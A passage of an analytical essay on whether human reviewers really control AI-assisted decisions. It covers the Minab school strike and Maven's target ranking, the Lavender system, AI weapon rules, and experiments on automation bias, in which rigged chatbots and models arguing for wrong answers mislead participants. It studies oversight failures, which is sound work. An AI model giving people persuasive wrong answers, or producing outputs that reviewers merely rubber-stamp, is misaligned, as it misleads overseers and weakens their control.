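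The draft legal justifications are more troubling. A lawyer reviewing a proposed strike on an IRGC naval facility can find every step of the argument correct, because armed forces may lawfully attack an enemy naval base. The mistake is in the factual premise, which the draft takes from the record. She might have asked how anyone knew what the building was if she had written the justification herself, but a finished draft gives her less reason to.

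Maven also sped up only part of the work. A computer can rank 1,000 records in minutes, but checking what is at 1,000 places requires new images and people to study them. If the North Korean effort covered, say, 3,000 sites in a year, checking 1,000 at that pace would take four months. When lists are quick to make but checks are still slow, a commander can strike fewer places, wait longer or check less. In February the administration wanted an overwhelming attack soon, so the only option left was to check less.

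### What the final approval added

The "kill chain" is the American military's term for the steps from intelligence to attack. Traditionally, intelligence analysts, image specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all take part. Cooper says people kept final authority over what to attack and when, and nothing in the published accounts contradicts him. According to The New Indian Express, people in most of these roles reviewed the Minab site.

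But they all started from the same record. Officials say confidence in the classification remained high from stage to stage. A commander who believes a site is a naval base, because everyone before her has said so, will approve the strike for what look like good reasons. She has the formal right to refuse, but overload and a false record leave her with little real authority.

Extra approvals add little when everyone reads the same data, as with Uber's two reviewers. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sites on a list are misclassified, and five people review each site. If each reviewer consults a different source, such as a new photograph or a local map, and has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake, on average fewer than one misclassified site will stay on the list. If all five read the same incorrect record, all 20 will stay, and the last person to sign may feel more certain because four colleagues have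 already agreed.

A reviewer can add something only if they have a reason for doubt from outside the record, or the kind of suspicion that led the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov to disbelieve a missile alarm in 1983. An outside reason was easy to find at Minab, where a search of maps and websites could have turned up the school's website. Spending ten minutes on such a search for each of 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people.

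The Pentagon used to employ people for checks of this kind. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 strategy that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. According to Bloomberg's sources, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90 percent to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

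None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and Centcom had decided not to involve them in planning. The officials do not claim that a review would have saved the school, and a specialist with the same old images might have missed it too. But mapping the civilians around a target includes looking for schools, and nobody else in the chain had that specific job.

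Pentagon doctrine also describes an "optional process" called target vetting, in which staff review new images and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom vetted targets before the war, but the school still ended up on the list, so either staff did not vet the school properly or the vetting did not turn up the analyst's remark.

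Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN story that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with a strong motive to present the story in the worst light. But if commanders saw such warnings and went ahead, they chose not to check a record they had reason to doubt, rather than simply being misled by it, and more information would not have been enough to prevent the strike.

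### People or software

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied the old data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, told Military Times that AI was not the main problem, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

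History supports part of this defence, since people have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff misidentified the building, and the databases that should have alerted them still listed the embassy at its old address. Centcom attached so much importance to the IRGC's navy that the Minab site might also have been on a shorter list drawn up by people.

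But the defence does not cover everything Bloomberg's sources describe. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why, and Palantir says this was never its job. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them. If staff thought the software had checked the data while the company thought staff had, nobody checked it. Maven could have contributed to the error this way without malfunctioning, because people trusted it to do something it did not do.

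"People" is also a very broad category to blame. It includes the staff who left the database alone, the officials who kept two systems unconnected, the defence secretary who cut the civilian-harm teams, and the commanders who approved the list. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former Centcom intelligence director, said that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. But the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility or named a commander. Some people knew about the school, but apparently not those who approved the strike. There was a similar gap in the SCHUFA case, where SCHUFA said that the banks decided, but the banks did not know how it had calculated the score.

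Focus' *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian report on Bloomberg's findings, cites a Pentagon official involved in the inquiry, who said that the military had been confident in its intelligence and that Minab had shown it should never be too confident.

### The military case for speed and precision

Commanders have serious reasons to want a system like Maven. Pentagon planners hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. A slow attack gives the enemy time to move weapons and shoot back, which may kill soldiers and civilians on both sides. Modern sensors also produce more data than any staff can read, and Cooper says AI helps his people process it quickly. Commanders who have to ignore most of their intelligence may miss evidence that a site is harmless as easily as evidence that it is dangerous.

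Precision can also protect civilians, because a guided missile that destroys one building does less damage than the unguided bombs that would have to cover a whole district to hit it. But at Minab, the weapons hit what the planners had chosen. As missiles become more accurate, the safety of people on the ground depends more on someone choosing the right building.

The argument from speed is strongest for targets that move or attack. A crew that detects an incoming missile may have only seconds, and a long human review could kill the people it is meant to protect. The argument is weaker for a fixed building on a list drawn up in advance. Laurie Blank, who served as a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets isn't the same as haste in combat, especially when a country chooses to start the operation. The school had stood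 there for about a decade. If planners had needed another day to check it, they could have left it off the first day's list and still struck the rest.

Matviyuk makes a similar distinction, based on his work. He favours more autonomy for drones and thinks automatic targeting suits large attacks on uncamouflaged targets. But his software detects less than half of the targets at the front because they are hidden, and he leaves the final strike to an operator. Iran's fixed installations were easier to find than camouflaged Ukrainian or Russian positions, but the difficulty at Minab was knowing who was using the building.

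### More AI to check the intelligence

After the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. According to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom also uses more public information and has stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many.

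A check of this kind could give people back some control. If the software compares a military record with a public map and reports that the map shows a school, the commander learns something she can verify and act on. PSG's AI interviewer similarly gathered information and left the recruiter to judge it. Such a check would have been useful at Minab, where the necessary facts were available and only had to reach the right person.

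Staff may treat an unflagged site as one that somebody has checked. Suppose again that the list has 20 wrong sites, and that analysts would find ten of them without the software. If the analysts now look only at flagged sites and the software flags 16 of the wrong ones, four remain instead of ten. If it flags only eight, 12 remain. The military can find out whether the software is helping by having people examine a random sample of unflagged targets from scratch, but that takes time, and the military used Maven in large part to save time.

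Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a planner may remove a school from one list after it is flagged, and a year later another planner may find the same school listed as a base. The people who decide what counts as an inconsistency also gain influence over which targets get a second look. Some of them work for Palantir, which employs several former senior officers and has staff with security clearances at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running.

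Meanwhile the Pentagon has expanded Maven's role. In March Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made it an official programme and pushed all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September. Also in March, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

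### Israel's Lavender system

Human approval had already come under scrutiny in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It rated each person by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the army's own sample had found the system wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, up to 3,700 of those people were not militants. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

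Maven reportedly passed on a mistake people had made, whereas Lavender, according to Abraham, made its own mistakes at a rate the army knew and accepted. A reviewer at Centcom could have caught the Minab error with a recent photograph. A reviewer in Israel had no comparable way to test a rating in 20 seconds, because no photograph shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. More time would help her only if she could also see the evidence behind the rating and compare it with other sources.

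### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy on such questions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Many such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive sets no general minimum level.

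None of this would have stopped the Minab strike. People chose the Tomahawks' target, and Maven is not a weapon. The definition depends on whether a person intervenes before the attack, and several did. A rule for decisions like this one would have to specify what those people must check, such as how old the images are or whether there are schools nearby.

Much the same limit applies to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. On 27 February, the day before the strike, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors.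 Anthropic went to court. Pirate Wires' *How the Military Is Using Palantir* describes Anthropic as Palantir's former AI partner.

A podcast by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes the court case as a battle over whether officials or private companies will control military AI. The Pentagon can argue that an elected government, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Anthropic can reply that it knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do, and that a company may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. When software takes over the work of employees who could have refused an order, a supplier's restrictions may partly replace that check. But Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons did not cover what Claude reportedly did in Maven, where it ranked targets and drafted justifications for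 people to approve. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of Anthropic's conditions, it could still have used Claude in the same way on 28 February.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts was due to present proposals for rules at the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. Even a treaty that banned every weapon that can choose its own targets would not apply to the software at Minab, unless it also covered systems that recommend targets to people.

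## Whether the human reviewer still decides

Uber's reviewers, the officers who approved the Minab strike and the judge in Dane County all had the right to reject what a machine gave them, but there is good evidence that this right made much difference only in the judge's case. A few cases cannot show which pattern is typical, but researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who decide with a machine's advice.

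Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not raise it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes drivers who followed satellite navigation into rivers and students in a simulated emergency who followed a robot away from the fire exits. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30 percent of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road.

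A reviewer has good reason to check a machine's output less if it is right 99 times in 100, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, so relying on a machine is not always a bias. People can also trust machines too little, and some stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) write in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that most research on everyday use of AI records what people say they do or intend to do, so nobody yet knows how often people let AI settle an important decision.

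### Shaw and Nave's experiments

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

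Some participants worked alone. The others had ChatGPT on the screen and could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting the machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. The table shows how many puzzles participants solved, including those on which they did not consult the chatbot.

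| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach on their own, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Participants may also have consulted it mostly on puzzles they couldn't solve. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure. It means a wrong chatbot led people to miss nearly a third of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved.

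Since the chatbot was right about half the time, participants who had it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles, roughly five points more than people without it. Their confidence rose from 65 to 77 percent and did not fall measurably when they happened to get more wrong answers. This may be the most worrying result for human review, because a reviewer who feels sure sees no reason to check again.

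The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants followed wrong advice about three-quarters of the time with or without the deadline, but the deadline made those who rejected it less likely to find the right answer. Across all three experiments, people who had consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one in 19.7 percent of cases. Under time pressure, they did so in only 6.2 percent. A hurried reviewer may still suspect that an answer is wrong but replace it with another wrong one.

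In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they had asked the AI for, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

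Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a reasoning test were less likely to.

Shaw and Nave see the results as evidence that AI has become a third system of human thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Much of the data can be explained more simply. ChatGPT is usually good at puzzles like these, and nobody told the participants that the researchers had tampered with it, so it was reasonable to follow its answers. This explanation works less well for the third experiment, where participants could see when it was wrong. But each of them saw only about three wrong answers, which is little to learn from. The puzzles also have one correct answer, so the experiments test whether people check the AI's answers and provide little evidence about how they weigh a case that no rule settles.

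### Feedback and rewards

The third experiment combined money with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied the feedback alone. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

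When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, they came to rely on the helpful model 67 percent of the time and on the unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. Without feedback, the model that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the model that was always right did no better, at 38 percent. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In a comparison where participants received feedback, they followed language models 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent of the time.

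These models were arguing to win, and no company would knowingly sell a tool that is always wrong. But a tool that is wrong in one case out of 20 may be harder to supervise, because a reviewer who never learns the results has even less chance of noticing the errors.

Rewards also seem to affect whether people use their own judgement. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer. Those with access to AI, whose advice was wrong, answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so they must have missed some questions they would have got right on their own. When accuracy earned money, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more. The paper concludes that AI had reduced their willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it.

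### When people and AI together beat both alone

A reviewer who overrides the AI more often does not necessarily improve the decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference between them as g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

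People working with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was mainly in decision tasks, where people choose among fixed options. In tasks such as writing or making images, the combination seemed to do slightly better, but the result was too uncertain to confirm this.

Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

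| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so overriding the AI either corrects a mistake or creates one. Out of 100 reviews, the AI misjudged 27 and the people using it misjudged 31. If they overrode it 20 times, for example, they corrected eight mistakes and created 12. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when it is wrong.

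This is a problem for the usual defence of human review. Organisations tend to give machines the decisions that machines make at least as well as staff do. On this evidence, letting a reviewer overrule the machine will make those decisions less accurate on average.

Newer experiments with generative AI have produced a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, which the second of these comparisons requires. The same researchers did both analyses, so the newer one is not an independent check. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each step.

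A human reviewer may add nothing even without deferring to the AI. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) took separate forecasts about new ventures from people and language models and combined them afterwards, so neither could influence the other. Adding the best human forecaster's predictions to the best model's did not improve on the model alone.

However, these averages mostly give equal weight to errors of the same kind. Suppose a reviewer of 1,000 proposed strikes wrongly rejects ten proper targets and stops one attack on a school. The list now has nine more errors than it would have had without her, but few people would want to remove her. When rare mistakes are far worse than common ones, a reviewer can be worth having even if she lowers average accuracy.

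Dividing the work may also be better than having one party check the other. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. The finding fits the hiring experiment at PSG, where software conducted the interviews and recruiters judged them.

### Measuring the reviewer's share

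Accuracy does not reveal how much of the outcome comes from the person. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer proposed a measure of this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). It relies on entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. If Y is the machine's output and Z is the final decision, the person's share of responsibility is

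H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once somebody knows the machine's output. The person's share is 0 if the decision can be predicted with certainty from the output, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict it at all.

Take a yes-or-no decision in which the machine says yes half the time, and let a reviewer reverse a share r of its outputs, treating yes and no alike. The final decision is then also yes half the time, so H(Z) is 1, and the person's share is

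−r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂ (1 − r).

With r at 2 percent, this is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029, or about 0.14.

| Override rate | Reviewer's share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The reviewer in the last row always does the opposite of what the machine proposes. This leaves the machine in control, since anyone who knows its output can predict the decision. The reviewer who scored 0.14 changed only 2 percent of the cases. Her score is higher than that because rare exceptions are hard to predict, so it should not be read as the share of cases she decides.

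For the Dane County judge, the share was about 0.83, based on counts from the half of the trial with recommendations. Knowing the formula's recommendation therefore helped little in predicting the judge's decision.

The measure does not show whether a reviewer judges well. A reviewer who reverses the machine whenever a ten-sided die lands on 1 has the same override rate (10 percent) and share (0.47) as one who reverses exactly the 10 percent of outputs that are wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode 7.3 percent of the correct answers they asked for and 20.2 percent of the wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, those rates would give a share of about 0.58, even though the reviewers would accept about four in five wrong outputs.

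A careful reviewer can also score zero. If she studies every file and the machine is right each time, she changes nothing, even though she would have caught a mistake. The score is therefore useful mainly as a warning. A share near zero means the reviewer makes almost no difference, and somebody then has to find out whether that is because the machine is excellent or because she isn't checking the files.

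Douer and Meyer found that the human share of responsibility is often low even when a system's design gives people major functions. Their measure averages over many decisions, so it cannot be used to determine who is responsible for a single one. They later studied responsibility after the event in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023).

### The responsibility gap

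Low shares lead to an old philosophical problem called the responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described it in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have known what it would do.
2. A machine that learns from data works out its own way of responding, so its designers cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
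3. The people who deploy it cannot do so either. They choose to switch it on, but they don't choose its individual outputs.
4. Holding the machine responsible makes no sense, because it cannot suffer a punishment.
5. So when such a machine does harm, it may be fair to hold nobody responsible.

Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility no longer cover them. Sparrow went further, arguing that armies should not use a weapon if nobody can answer for the deaths it causes, because fighting a war justly requires that somebody can.

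The main reply rejects the first premise, at least if that premise requires control over each output. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground cannot control which child it bites, but he is responsible for the bite. Designers and deployers likewise have indirect control. They choose the training data, the cutoff and the cases the system handles, and they decide how much to test it and when to stop it. They can't foresee each mistake, but they can often estimate how many there will be. A company that knows 5 percent of its fraud flags are wrong, and still suspends every flagged driver without a hearing, has chosen to suspend some honest drivers.

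People who think the gap exists can answer that this makes the company responsible for taking a risk, which may be less than responsibility for the harm. Suppose a hospital tests a system thoroughly and uses it only where it beats doctors, but a patient dies because of an error nobody could have anticipated. Blaming the hospital seems unfair. But people already live with such cases, as when a well-tested drug has an unknown side effect. The law can make the manufacturer pay without finding it at fault. That compensates the family, though it may not satisfy them if they want somebody to answer for the death.

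The reply seems strong enough for most of the systems organisations now use to make decisions about people. In the SCHUFA case, and reportedly before the Minab strike, somebody had the relevant knowledge, but the people with the formal right to decide did not. An organisation can close such a gap by making one person responsible for finding out. The philosophical gap would remain, but it is a problem mainly for systems whose behaviour nobody can estimate in advance.

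### Blame without control

Organisations can also fill the gap by holding the wrong person responsible. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times quotes her as saying that a human in a highly automated system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. The reviewer is then blamed instead of the people who designed her job.

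Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, gives the example of a partly self-driving car whose driver must be ready to take over. Drivers need about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately again. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 140 metres in ten seconds. If a child runs into the road 40 metres ahead, the driver cannot regain control in time, but the law may still hold her liable.

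People may also accept responsibility without being ready to act on it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research in which people who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware of the traffic. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when using such a car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

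Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which people merely rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. He points out that laws on fully automated decisions may not apply to them. Article 22 of the GDPR has this problem because it covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. One of his examples is a police officer who receives the name of an air passenger whom software considers suspicious. Wagner argues that the officer is free to ignore the name but very unlikely to do so. His evidence for that is thin, since it comes from conversations with people who know the field. He also cites an EU border agency figure that guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

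A reviewer who had an hour and the full file but signed without opening it deserves blame, and Elish's argument does not excuse her. But it is unfair to blame a reviewer whose job gave her no realistic way to find the mistake. An investigator should therefore establish what the reviewer could have found out before considering what she signed.

### Laws that require human oversight

Many laws respond to risky automation by requiring a person to oversee it. In a 2022 article, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies on government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting bad recommendations and correcting for a system's bias. As a result, he wrote, the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because an employee will supposedly catch its errors, and later blame the employee.

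Green would shift the burden to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that it suits the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could go ahead.

Green's proposal would have exposed weak reviews like Uber's early on, because the company would have needed evidence that its reviewers caught mistakes. But testing takes time, and an agency whose present decisions are bad would have to keep making them until the tests were complete. Green also relied on experiments available in 2022. Later experiments suggest that oversight can improve when people have feedback and a reason to be accurate, but they don't suggest that it becomes reliable.

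Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, is probably the most detailed requirement of this kind. It applies to high-risk systems, including many of those used in recruitment, worker management, credit scoring and courts. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

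For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Requiring separate checks makes this stricter than Uber's two-person rule, though both people may still be looking at the same blurred picture.

Article 14's main weakness is that it concentrates on what the overseer is able to do. It sets no minimum time per case and does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, because people often trust machines even after a warning. A company could explain the bias in a training course, install a button for rejecting the output and still give each reviewer 200 files a day. A regulator might conclude that oversight was not "effective", but the article does not clearly oblige the company to collect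 the evidence the regulator would need.

These duties were to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's account of the EU's digital omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay gives companies time to test whether their reviewers can find errors, but Article 14 does not require them to. The Act does not cover military systems, so it would not have applied to a review like the one before the Minab strike.

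### Conditions for a review that works

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that a reviewer needs time, information, incentives and enough mental engagement to contest an output. The experiments and earlier cases support a similar list and suggest what each item involves.

Reviewers need enough time to work out a better answer as well as to spot a wrong one. Shaw and Nave's hurried participants often rejected a wrong answer without finding the right one. AI can make that time harder to find by producing more work to review. The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study at an American technology company in which generative AI raised productivity but also brought mental fatigue and weaker decisions.

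Independent information is information the machine did not use or could not interpret, such as a driver's explanation of a detour. Without it, the reviewer can only repeat the machine's reasoning, and on many tasks she'll do that worse than the machine. She also needs the skill to use what she learns. Shaw and Nave cite research on doctors who became worse at diagnosing unaided after repeatedly relying on AI during endoscopies. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to prevent this kind of decline.

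A reviewer's power to reject an AI's decision depends on the consequences she faces for rejecting it. Suppose an employer blames her ten times as much for clearing a cheat as for suspending an honest driver. If she wants to minimise blame, she will override a fraud flag only when she is more than 91 percent sure that it is wrong, since at 10/11 both choices carry the same expected blame. She may therefore approve nearly every flag despite having full formal authority to reject them. The employer can change this while keeping the same software, by treating both mistakes as equally serious or by having someone else judge her reasons.

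Feedback is the hardest condition to meet, because many errors, such as the rejection of a good applicant, seldom come to light. One solution is to slip test cases with known mistakes into the queue. If a reviewer gets ten a day, she and her employer will know after a five-day week whether she catches 45 out of 50 or only ten. But the test covers only mistakes that somebody has thought of. Catching a fake file that labels a clear picture of a playground "naval base" wouldn't show that she would notice a false record that looks normal.

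An organisation may not be able to afford all of this for every case. A reviewer who has 2.4 minutes for each of 200 files could instead spend 24 minutes on each of 20 and let the machine decide the other 180 alone. Her 20 decisions would probably be much better, and if she chose the files at random, the organisation could use them to estimate how often the machine is wrong. But it would have to admit that it fully automates 90 percent of its decisions, and in Europe Article 22 would apply to those with serious effects on people. If she looks quickly at all 200 files, the organisation can claim that a person made every decision, so it has a legal reason to prefer the weaker review.

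## The argument that machines cannot care

A reviewer with plenty of time and good information may still be less accurate than the machine she checks. Some critics would keep her anyway because, they argue, she can care about the person whose file she is reading and the machine cannot. Critics mean several different things by this claim, and some versions are easier to defend than others.

### Fifty years of the argument

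In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. *The Limits of Computation* treats it as a precursor of ChatGPT. Weizenbaum was disturbed that people confided in ELIZA, and in 1976 he published a book about what computers should not do. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of the book, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, which can in principle be programmed. Choosing comes from judgement, which includes things that can't be calculated, such as emotions. He concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.

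The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that a computer would learn about the world differently from a human child, so its intelligence would stay alien to some human affairs. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that a patient treated by a machine might come to regard himself as an object.

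Writing about language in 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. A reader follows a story partly because she cares how it ends, and Haugeland doubted that a machine with nothing at stake could understand one. Language models now summarise and discuss stories well, so either understanding a story requires less caring than he thought, or a machine can summarise and discuss one well without understanding it.

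Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist influenced by Haugeland, distinguished reckoning from judgement in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Computers reckon when they calculate or find patterns in data. He thought judgement also requires a commitment to the world that the data describe. Someone with judgement knows that a file is about a real person, cares whether it is accurate, and stops relying on it if the facts contradict it. Before the Minab strike, Maven reckoned from a record that listed the building as a "naval base". Judgement would have meant asking whether the record still matched the building, which the people who approved the strike apparently did not do either. Smith argued that no existing approach to AI produces judgement, but he did not claim that machines could never have it.

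Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, applied similar ideas to weapons that choose their own targets. They argue that nobody can write moral judgement down as rules for a machine to follow, and that even a machine that always picked the right target could not pick it for the right reasons. They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Many people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose, however well they behaved. Purves and colleagues think there is always a reason not to use such a weapon, but they do not call for an absolute ban, because making far fewer mistakes than soldiers do might outweigh that reason.

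These texts contain three claims that need different evidence. The first is that someone who does not care may make worse decisions. The second is that people may deserve a decider who can understand what the decision means to them, even if the result would be the same. The third is that caring may matter because it makes people hesitate and refuse.

### Whether an uncaring decider decides worse

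The argument that machines make worse decisions starts from the premise that no rule can list in advance everything that might matter in a case. Only someone who cares about the person, the argument goes, will notice what the rule leaves out, and machines do not care. A machine would therefore reject the appeal of the tenant who missed the deadline because she was in hospital, since nothing would make her illness stand out.

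The premise about noticing is the weak one. It fits a program that works through a written list, but a language model learns from a vast amount of text and can respond to details nobody listed. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested models on cases like the tenant's. They used another model to generate 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were fair. Others were unjust or absurd, came from someone with no authority, or allowed a justified exception. One simulated user was a journalist under an authoritarian censor.

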